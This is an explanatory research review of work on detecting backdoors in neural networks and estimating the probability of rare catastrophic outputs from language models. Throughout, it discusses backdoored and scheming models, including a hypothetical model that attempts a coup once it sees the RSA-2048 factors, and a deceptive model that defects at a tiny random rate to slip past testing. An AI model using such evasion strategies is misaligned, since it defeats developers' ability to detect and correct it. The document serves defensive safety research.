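In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) used a game to study when backdoor detection is possible in principle, which experiments on particular backdoors can't determine. The game uses a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions whose outputs are 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution $D$ and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
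2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but the probability that it differs on a random input from $D$ can be at most $\varepsilon$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability ½, and has to determine which.

The defender can fully inspect the function it receives. The trigger has to be random because the attacker could otherwise take any two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and neither would look more suspicious than the other.

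If the defender has unlimited computing time, its best guaranteed probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F}))\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. It governs how many examples are necessary to learn a function from the class, and for a neural network it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender can therefore win reliably if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$.

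Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000, and $D$ gives equal probability to 1,000 inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of outputs. If $\varepsilon$ is $1/1{,}000$, the attacker can change the output only on the trigger. The result is another pattern from the class, as ordinary as the original, so the defender can only guess.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. The defender runs the function it was given on 200,000 random inputs and learns a new function from the results. There is at most a 20% chance that the sample includes an input on which $f^*$ and $f$ differ. If it doesn't, the defender has in effect learned from $f$ alone, with an average error of at most $1{,}000/200{,}000$, or 0.5%. The defender repeats this many times with new samples, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the suspicious input, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function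 it was given. This strategy, which ARC calls distillation plus ensembling, wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class has an efficient defence. But Christiano and colleagues proved, under two cryptographic assumptions, that there is no efficient defence for the class of polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The first assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that an efficient program can scramble circuits so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour.

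In the proof, the attacker starts with a function that uses a secret key to produce random-looking outputs, and scrambles its circuit. To insert the backdoor, the attacker removes the part of the key that determines the output on $x^*$, hard-codes the opposite output, and scrambles the circuit again. The two functions differ on one input out of $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of input bits. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, but an efficient one can do only negligibly better than guessing.

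Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a circuit. ARC thinks trained networks could still be obfuscated in a looser sense, which would also make explanations harder to find. A defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger, and ARC suggests watching a model's whole training process might give developers a similar advantage.

The successful defence may not carry over to deceptive alignment either. It works because a random sample will probably miss a randomly chosen trigger. But a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about its situation, and a new model trained to imitate it might become deceptive for the same reasons. The Alignment Research Center therefore suspects the defence exploits a flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deception.

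A more promising defence applies to decision trees, which check one input bit at a time until they reach a leaf that gives the output, 0 or 1. The defender only has to follow the suspicious input to its leaf and flag the input if the leaf is very deep. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely and $\varepsilon = 2^{-60}$. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, so its chance of reaching any leaf at depth 30 or more is less than one in a million.

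The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree, at depth $a$, and another in the backdoored tree, at depth $b$. The trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and these inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. This fraction can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so $a + b$ must be at least 60. Since the trigger is random, $a$ is almost certainly below 30, and $b$ must then be above 30. The defence takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. The paper calls it mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its output.

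### Detectors without explanations

Few of the detectors in the experiments are mechanistic in this sense. The Mahalanobis detector stores the mean and covariance of some activations, but nothing about how those activations produce the answer. A heuristic explanation might also contain means and covariances, but they would be derived from the weights and used to explain the output. ARC's ε procedure needs such an explanation because it works by leaving out parts of the explanation.

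If the Mahalanobis distance detected every backdoor, this would suggest that different mechanisms leave different traces inside a network, and that detecting them may not require an explanation. It would not show that explanations work, and the poor results on Llama don't refute ARC's idea, because these detectors don't use explanations. The functional attribution method is a partial exception, because it tests whether two outputs depend on the same weights, but it does not determine what those weights do.

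Attribution patching also measures effects on the answer. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its attribution-based methods consistently beat detectors that look only at activations. The one clear success was on judging whether one sentence implies another, where an attribution-based detector scored 0.957 on Mistral, while the same scoring rule applied to activations scored 0.513.

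A detector can also respond to something that does not cause the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that continue an English prompt in French or German after a fixed trigger. Autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch in language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

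Local statistics can also miss an unusual mechanism entirely. Thomas Read found an example that Christiano and colleagues include in their paper. With 21 input bits, the original formula is $x_{21} \wedge x_{20}$, and the backdoored one is equivalent to

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge \dots \wedge x_{20}) \vee (x_{21} \wedge x_{20}).$$

They disagree on only one of about two million inputs, the one where $x_{21}$ is 0 and all the other bits are 1. The backdoor is easy to detect in this form because the first bracket is 1 on only about one input in a million. But Read rearranged the formula so that every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A detector that checks the gates one by one then finds nothing unusual on the trigger. To catch the backdoor, it would first have to rewrite the formula, and so learn something about how the parts work together.

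Jenner and colleagues expect that any interpretability method good enough to be useful should solve today's detection benchmarks quite easily. An explanation-based detector could therefore be tested on the same benchmarks, with the Mahalanobis distance as the baseline. However, the researchers warn that tests with known answers may be poor substitutes for realistic cases. A backdoored model has already produced its bad behaviour during training, whereas a scheming model might act against its developers for the first time after deployment. Fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but it makes no sense against a scheming model, because the trusted data is just the normal training data, on which the model already behaves well.

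## How can the probability of an output too rare to sample be estimated?

If a model first acts against its developers after deployment, they will have had no example of the bad behaviour to study beforehand. They could still try to estimate how likely it is. In low probability estimation (LPE), the number to estimate is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1],$$

where $C$ is the catastrophe detector, $M$ the model and $D$ the input distribution.

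The obvious method is to run the model on many random inputs and count the catastrophes. If the true probability is one in 100,000, an estimate with a 10% error takes about ten million runs, according to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). In a million runs, two models with true probabilities of $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-20}$ will almost certainly both produce no catastrophes, so counting can't tell them apart.

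Even very small probabilities can matter. Suppose one input in ten million leads to a catastrophe. A test on a million inputs has a 90% chance of finding none, but a billion inputs in deployment would lead to about 100 catastrophes. ARC points out that a deceptive model could exploit this by misbehaving at random with a small, constant probability, without needing to recognise when it was in training. Inputs that are rare in training can also become common later, for example because attackers look for them.

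### What adversarial training can miss

Adversarial training can remove a bad behaviour only after someone has found an input that produces it. If a model misbehaves once it believes the year is 2032, testers would have to write news articles from 2032 that convince it. A capable model might notice a single implausible detail, such as the name of the president.

With LPE, testers could supply a distribution instead of a convincing article. Hilton suggests that they could choose the president's name and other doubtful details at random, so that some combination might make the model misbehave, without having to find that combination. He imagines an algorithm that finds three neurons, each of which checks one detail, and determines that the model misbehaves when all three fire. The algorithm could then estimate how often the model misbehaves without having an input that causes it. Developers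 could train the model to lower this estimate, and so remove the hidden behaviour.

The estimates may not need to be precise. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a harmless model to produce by accident, whereas a deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. If the probability of a catastrophic action were, for example, $10^{-40}$ for the harmless model and $10^{-15}$ for the deceptive one, estimates that were wrong by a factor of a thousand would still distinguish them.

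### Multiplying instead of sampling

ARC uses a simple example to show how knowledge of a network's structure could make such estimates affordable. Suppose $C$ marks an output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and the structure of $M$, $C$ and $D$ shows that the conditions are independent. If each one holds for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

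Random sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to find a single catastrophe. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million runs, a million for each, but the result is rough because a million runs contain only one example of each condition on average. A hundred times as many runs would bring each of the three estimates to within about 10%, and would still be billions of times fewer than random sampling needs.

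Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher than the product, but the three separate counts would be the same. The explanation therefore has to capture any dependence between the conditions.

Matolcsi objects that some of these connections are outside the network. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is $(2/10{,}000)^3$, or $8 \times 10^{-12}$. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, and an analysis of the network can't reveal how often they do. ARC answers that an estimate needs to reflect only the correlations that the model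 represents in its weights. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but thinks it leaves little hope of predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model usually contains no information about how often its users will provoke such behaviour.

### Modelling activations layer by layer

ARC described a more general procedure, layer-by-layer activation modelling, for real networks, where we are not given a list of three independent conditions. It treats $M$ and $C$ as one network made of functions $f_0, f_1, \dots, f_{n-1}$. Each function maps the activations of one layer to those of the next, so $x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i)$. The final value $x_n$ is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

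1. For each layer, choose a family of probability distributions that is simple enough to work with.
2. Start with the input distribution, $P_0 = D$.
3. Given the distribution $P_i$ for one layer, work out how $f_i$ transforms it, and let $P_{i+1}$ be the closest match in the next layer's family.
4. After the last layer, read off the probability that $P_n$ gives to the value 1.

If the family consists of finite lists of inputs, the procedure runs the network on each input in the list. The answer is exact, but it is 0 unless the list contains a catastrophic input, so a useful family has to cover inputs that nobody has tried.

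One option is to model each layer's activations as a Gaussian, the covariance propagation method that ARC also considered for anomaly detection. The Gaussian closest to the transformed activations in KL divergence is the one with the same mean and covariance. Developers could then search for an input Gaussian that maximizes the estimated probability of catastrophe, and train $M$ to lower that estimate.

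A Gaussian can match an output's mean and variance exactly and still give a very inaccurate probability for a rare event. Suppose a network takes two independent standard Gaussian inputs, replaces negative values with 0 (an operation called ReLU) and adds the results, and a catastrophe occurs when the sum is above 6. The sum has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.68. In a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, 6 is 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated probability of catastrophe is $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$. The true probability is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, more than 70,000 times higher. ReLU reduces the variance by removing the negative half of each input, but large positive values remain as common as before. Hilton reported a similar problem in language models, where a Gaussian that fitted most of the outputs did not capture the tails.

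ARC's other version represents a layer's activations as a sum of features,

$$\sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where each $v_j$ is a fixed direction and each strength $a_j$ varies independently with its own distribution. This family can include features that are almost always off. Suppose two features are each on one time in a thousand, with strength 1, and a catastrophe requires both. The independent-features model gives the correct probability, $10^{-6}$. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance for the total strength would put the chance of it exceeding 1.5 below $10^{-200}$.

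Sparse autoencoders usually learn such features from samples, which are unlikely to include a catastrophe. ARC instead derives each layer's features from the distribution over the previous layer and uses a formula to measure the fit. In principle, this method is sensitive to events that no sample contains, but the formula still gives little weight to features that matter only in rare cases.

ARC considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed because it discards how a network computed each value. Let $h$ be a complicated function that is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. The first layer of a network computes $h(x)$ and passes it on together with $x$. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two values match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1. But the layer-by-layer approach models the first layer's output with a simple distribution,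 which can't represent how $h(x)$ depends on $x$. It therefore treats the stored and recomputed values as independent coin flips and estimates the probability of a match as ½. To correct this estimate, an explanation would have to cover both layers at once and show that they do the same computation.

Another difficulty is that a reasonable estimate may not correspond to any distribution over possible inputs. Suppose a function is equally likely to be 0 on all $N$ inputs or 1 on exactly one of them, and there is no efficient way to determine which. The sensible estimate of the share of inputs that give 1 is $1/(2N)$. But an estimate based on a distribution over real inputs can be above 0 only if one of those inputs gives 1. Allowing impossible combinations of activations would solve this, but would give wrong answers for a network that checks its own activations for consistency. ARC suggests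 tracking only summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, even if no distribution has exactly those values.

### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The researchers always took the token with the highest logit, so the input alone determined the output. They used the output of a particular token $t$ as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

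The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish words and fragments of Python code. Within each input, the tokens at different positions were independent. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then tested the methods on tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, usually 256 for each model and distribution. Each method had a budget of roughly $2^{16}$ (about 65,000) runs of the model. With that budget, ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of 0.

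Two of the methods use importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution $q$ where the event is common and reweighting the results to correct for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose one input in ten from $q$ produces the token, and each of these inputs is 100 million times as likely under $q$ as under $p$. Each success then counts as $10^{-8}$, and the estimate is $0.1 \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-9}$.

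- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** uses gradients to find input tokens that tend to raise the logit of $t$, and makes them more common. It still chooses each position independently.
- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs on which $t$ has a high logit. It can therefore find combinations, for example if $t$ has a high logit only when the last two input tokens are the same.

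The other two methods extrapolate from the network's activity on ordinary inputs, so they do not need an input that produces the token.

- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** records the activations just before the logits on $n$ random inputs. It splits each set of activations into a part $a$, which lies along one direction that is important for producing $t$, and a remainder $b$. It then assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, combines every $a$ with every $b$, and counts how many of the $n^2$ combinations would produce $t$.
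- **Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD)** fits a roughly Gaussian curve to the gap between the logit of $t$ and the highest logit.

QLD can turn 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and a sorting trick avoids checking each one. In an idealised case where $a$ and $b$ contribute equally to the output, detecting a probability $p$ takes about $p^{-1/2}$ samples instead of $p^{-1}$. For a probability of one in a billion, this is about 32,000 samples instead of a billion. If only $a$ or only $b$ affects the output, QLD doesn't reduce the number of samples needed.

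To score an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so errors of the same proportion count the same however rare the token is. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. For comparison, the researchers scored the best single constant estimate, which represents ordinary sampling.

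| Method | Average loss, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Both importance sampling methods had a lower average loss than QLD on every model. QLD beat both of them in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish text with the one-layer model. GLD was barely better than a constant estimate. MHIS did best on the largest model, which the researchers attribute to more complex interactions between input tokens. But even its loss of 1.48 is what an estimate about eleven times too high would receive.

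These scores also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Many raw estimates were 0, which would give an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Someone estimating the probability of a real catastrophe would have no true probabilities for fitting such a curve.

QLD's main problem was its independence assumption. It improved with many more samples, but levelled off at a worse score than the importance sampling methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which uses the same setting, explains why the assumption can fail. QLD rescales the activations so that $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if $a$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $b = a^2$, their correlation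 is 0 even though $a$ determines $b$. QLD would then combine $a = 0$ with $b = 1$, which never happens in the network.

Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have done even better, but the researchers did not test them because they were more interested in extrapolation. They also note that a single token is an unrealistic catastrophe, since a developer could filter it out. More complex events still fit the definition of low probability estimation. For instance, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that another language model answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs.

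### Randomness in inputs and in answers

Wu and Hilton measured how often a random input leads to a fixed answer. Deployed chatbots usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same question can receive a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed question.

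The researchers asked five models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% received at least one harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities with fewer samples by using importance sampling with an unsafe version of the same model. They created this version by activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's activations, in this case to make refusals less likely. They sampled answers from the steered model and weighted each one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the steered model. These weights can vary widely if the two models are too different, so the researchers tried mixing the models' predictions, or switching back to the original model after the first few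 tokens. The results matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about $10^{-4}$.

The method also produced much smaller estimates, but these are harder to check. Rewording one harmful question raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. The reference sample of 10,000 answers could confirm the higher figure but provides almost no evidence about the lower one.

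Other researchers have reached rare answers without an unsafe model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random walk through complete answers to study a small model trained on children's stories. The rare event is a story with an unusually high reading level.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but pause at intervals to compare the partial answers. They sort similar ones into groups, then copy those in sparse groups and discard some from crowded groups. If they make five copies of a partial answer with weight 0.01, each gets a weight of 0.002, so the total stays the same. This keeps the estimate correct on average however they form the groups, though good groups make it more precise.

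The best results came from grouping early partial answers by the model's internal activations and later ones by the text's toxicity. On one story prompt, ordinary sampling gave an estimate of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ for the probability of a toxic continuation. With about a seventieth as many samples per run, three versions of the new method had average estimates within 5% of this figure, while Angell and colleagues' method was 35% above it. But the figure comes from only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so its standard error is nearly 30%. The estimates also varied greatly from run to run, so the comparison is weak evidence for ranking the methods.

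Wang and colleagues estimate the chance of a safety violation across a population of users, a known share of whom are attackers. They break a rare event into a series of more common steps. For instance, an event with a probability of $10^{-5}$ can be split into five steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of occurring once the previous steps have occurred. Unlike in ARC's three-condition example, the steps don't have to be independent. With 20,000 samples per step, the method takes about 100,000 samples instead of ten million. To define the steps, they use a safety model's internal activations to measure how close a conversation is to a violation. This requires labelled examples of violations, which developers would not have for a catastrophe that has never happened.

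*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, covers variation in both the questions and the answers. For each test question, the researchers estimate the probability that a sampled answer shows a bad behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast how high the probability will be for the worst question in a much larger deployment.

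Let $p_n$ be the probability that only one question in $n$ exceeds. The forecast relies on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, under which

$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b, \qquad \psi_n = -\log(-\log p_n),$$

for large $n$ and some constants $a$ and $b$. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it. Suppose the worst question in 100 has a one-in-nine-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-3,000 chance. The line then predicts about one in 55 for the worst in 10,000, and one in seven for the worst in 100,000.

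Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten in 86% of the misuse tests. But the method assumes that the deployment questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, and that the trend continues. The test questions could give no warning of a model that misbehaves only once it believes the year is 2032, because its probability of misbehaving might jump from almost zero to almost one when it sees convincing evidence of the date.

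| Work | What varies | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | The input text | The answer to each input |
| Wang and colleagues | The user and conversation | The share of attackers |
| Angell and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | The sampled answer | The question |
| Jones and colleagues | The question and the sampled answer | The distribution of questions |

ARC's definition can cover all of these cases. Hilton notes that the random numbers a model uses to choose its tokens can count as part of the input $x$. But a result for one source of randomness doesn't carry over to another. A model could be very unlikely to give a harmful answer to one question, yet certain to give one to another that nobody has tested.

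### Estimates without explanations

These results are a problem for judging explanations by their uses, because methods that explain nothing can estimate rare-event probabilities well, and such methods did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison. MHIS finds inputs that produce a token and weights them correctly, but doesn't show why the network produces it. Angell and colleagues' steered model can give an accurate probability without identifying what makes the original model misbehave. Liu and colleagues' method uses activations only to help decide which partial answers to copy.

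The comparison was not a strong test of explanations, however, because search beat only a crude form of extrapolation. QLD relies on random samples, uses only the activations just before the logits, and makes one assumption about how those activations combine. It doesn't trace how earlier layers produced them, so the experiments did not test a full explanation. Hilton hopes for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers.

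ARC's main reply is that search fails when nobody can find a bad input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return 0. But knowing what the network computes makes it easy to estimate the probability without finding such an input. Treating the output as random gives $2^{-256}$.

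They also argue that extrapolation could lead to better training methods. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which is adversarial training. Training it to lower an extrapolated estimate could remove a behaviour that no search had found. The closest existing technique is latent adversarial training, which looks for changes to a network's activations that would make it misbehave. It doesn't need a bad input either, but the changed activations may be ones that no input can produce.

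The hash example shows that search has a limit, but not that explanations can go beyond that limit in trained networks. Wu and Hilton's experiments could not test this because they used random sampling to find the true probabilities. Every token tested had therefore appeared on at least one random input, so the experiments left out the cases in which ARC expects search to fail.

A better test would use a network designed to produce the output with a known probability. For example, a researcher could add a backdoor that activates only when the hash of the input begins with 100 zero bits. The researcher would know that the probability is about $2^{-100}$, or $8 \times 10^{-31}$, without finding a trigger. Importance sampling would return 0, while an algorithm that found the check inside the network could get the right answer. But the algorithm would need to analyze only the backdoor, so success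 would not show that it could explain the rest of the network.

Hilton still favours judging an explanation by the estimates it makes possible, because it was confusing why an explanation should have to meet the standard set by surprise accounting. But sampling can also produce good estimates, and good estimates alone do not distinguish an explanation from a good search. ARC must therefore also require the estimate to be mechanistic, a term it has not formally defined.

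### A trigger that nobody can write down

The RSA-2048 backdoor is a harder test of ARC's reply. Matolcsi considers a scheming model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, then attempts a coup. Humanity will eventually have enough computing power to find the factors, and the model will be able to check them.

Suppose testers use prompts that each contain a random 1,024-bit number, and that both prime factors have this length. The chance that a prompt contains one of them is

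$$2 \times 2^{-1024} \approx 10^{-308}.$$

Importance sampling would return 0, because finding a successful input would mean factoring RSA-2048. An explanation could give a better estimate. An algorithm might find the step that divides RSA-2048 by the number in the prompt and checks for a remainder. It could then use the fact that exactly two numbers of this length pass the check to estimate the probability as $10^{-308}$, without finding either number. ARC's reply succeeds in this narrow sense.

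But the correct answer is almost useless. Matolcsi points out that a training signal this small would be indistinguishable from noise, so training against it would probably not change the model's plan. The number is also a poor guide to the real risk, because the chance that the model sees the factors could rise from $10^{-308}$ to nearly 1 if somebody publishes them.

A different input distribution could fix this. Hilton suggests that testers could define a distribution by a property of its inputs, even if they can't produce any examples. For a hash function, it could be all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. For Matolcsi's model, it could be all prompts that contain a factor of RSA-2048. Nobody can sample from this distribution, but an algorithm that used an explanation of the check could work out that the model nearly always misbehaves on it. The estimated probability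 of misbehavior would then be close to 1, which would be a strong training signal.

The testers would still have to think of the right property. An explanation of the network might reveal that property, since the check is part of the network. But a large network could contain many conditions that almost never hold, most of them harmless, and the algorithm would have to identify the ones that lead to a catastrophe. Hilton acknowledges that an estimator may need advice that points out a backdoor.

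Matolcsi doubts that LPE will work even for less contrived events. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a death threat. A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi can't see how to add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the internet, the estimate depends on what it finds there.

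ARC accepts that accurate estimates are impossible in general, and hopes instead for estimates that use all the information available to the model or to the process that trained it. It gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically when its input solves a certain logic puzzle. The puzzle has $k$ clauses, each of which rules out one of the eight possible settings of three variables. If someone chose the puzzle at random, $(7/8)^k$ is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a random input solves it, even if nobody can find a solution. But if training selected the puzzle because it has many solutions, this estimate would be far too low. Training must have used some information to select the puzzle, and ARC hopes to build up the estimate alongside training so that it includes the same information.

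After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not explain what it means for an estimate to include everything that training "knows" about, for example, a story that ends in a death threat. The idea is clearer for a scheming model's own plans, since the model may have an estimate of how likely the factors of RSA-2048 are to appear. But that estimate would be part of the model's reasoning when it plans the coup. Matolcsi doesn't see how passing distributions through the network would extract the estimate, and considers extracting it more or less the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

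## Why compare explanations with random sampling?

ARC had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate, and the explanation behind it, was good enough until 2025, when it chose random sampling. An explanation π is good enough if an estimator that uses it is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of compute. ARC values this standard because researchers can check it by proof or experiment, and because it is tied to the useful task of estimating properties such as the probability of a catastrophe.

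Sampling is hard to beat because its accuracy does not depend on how complicated the network is. If a network outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, running it on 10,000 random inputs typically estimates that share to within half a percentage point, whether the network has a hundred weights or a trillion.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator, given a suitable short explanation, can always do at least this well. In its first version, there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ for every architecture $M$, and a short explanation π for every choice of weights $\theta$. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the estimate $\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon)$ then meets three conditions:

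1. It takes time $O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$.
2. Its squared error is at most
$$\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$
3. It is mechanistic.

Here $M_\theta$ is the function the architecture computes with weights $\theta$. In the safety application, it would be the model followed by the catastrophe detector. The input $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ and $\mathrm{Var}_x$ are the mean and variance over all such strings. $\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)$ is the time one run takes, and $O$ hides a constant factor. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and time. "Short" means $\pi$ is at most a constant factor larger than $\theta$.

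Both bounds come from random sampling. Running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs takes $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as long as running it once, and the average of the results has an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the output is 1 on half of inputs and 0 on the rest, sampling takes 10,000 runs and has an expected squared error of $0.0001 \times 0.25 = 0.000025$. The square root is 0.005, which is the half a percentage point mentioned above.

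This version fails because π can simply contain the average output, which the estimator then copies out. ARC's repair gives the function a second input $c$, called the context, and requires accuracy on average over random contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

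The other two conditions stay the same. π may depend on $\theta$ but not on $c$, so whoever writes π does not know which context it will be used for. Suppose $M_\theta$ plays chess against itself, $c$ is the starting position, $x$ supplies the players' random numbers, and the output is 1 if White wins. If $c$ has 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ possible contexts, which is far too many for π to list White's chances in each, so π has to contain information that helps with positions in general.

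ARC requires accuracy only on average because some contexts may be impossibly hard. For example, $c$ could be a computer program that $M_\theta$ runs on the input $x$. An explanation written before anyone chose a program could not help with the worst possible program.

ARC defends the principle by arguing that looking at random inputs should never be better than deliberately choosing what to look at. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a simple calculation that assumes independence gives 50%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, ARC expects to find a structural reason for it. For example, several gates might share inputs, as in the three-input circuit where ignoring the shared $x_2$ gave $\tfrac1{16}$ instead of $\tfrac18$. In that case, π could specify the shared inputs.

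Alternatively, the output might depend on only the first ten bits, and the circuit might happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π should include the fact that only those ten bits matter, but it doesn't need to include the 49%, because the estimator can compute that by trying all 1,024 combinations.

This second case also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the combinations and treat the others as equally likely to give 0 or 1. Its expected squared error is about 0.00012, a quarter of the 0.00049 for 512 random samples. No explanation could reduce the error much further, because the unchecked outputs follow no pattern. ARC expects the same kind of estimator to beat sampling by far more in networks with a lot of structure.

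The principle is bold because it implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies, without having them play. It guarantees only that a suitable π exists, but ARC has a separate version in which an algorithm must find π alongside training.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic?

Random sampling meets the first two conditions on average, so the principle would be trivial without the third. It is a conjecture about explanations only because of the word "mechanistic".

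ARC's main example is an estimator that has run a network on 100 inputs and got the output 1 every time. Suppose π suggests an average of 0 and contains no other information about the network's structure. A sampling-based estimator returns 1, because it assumes that the 100 inputs are representative. A mechanistic estimator returns

$$\frac{100}{2^n}.$$

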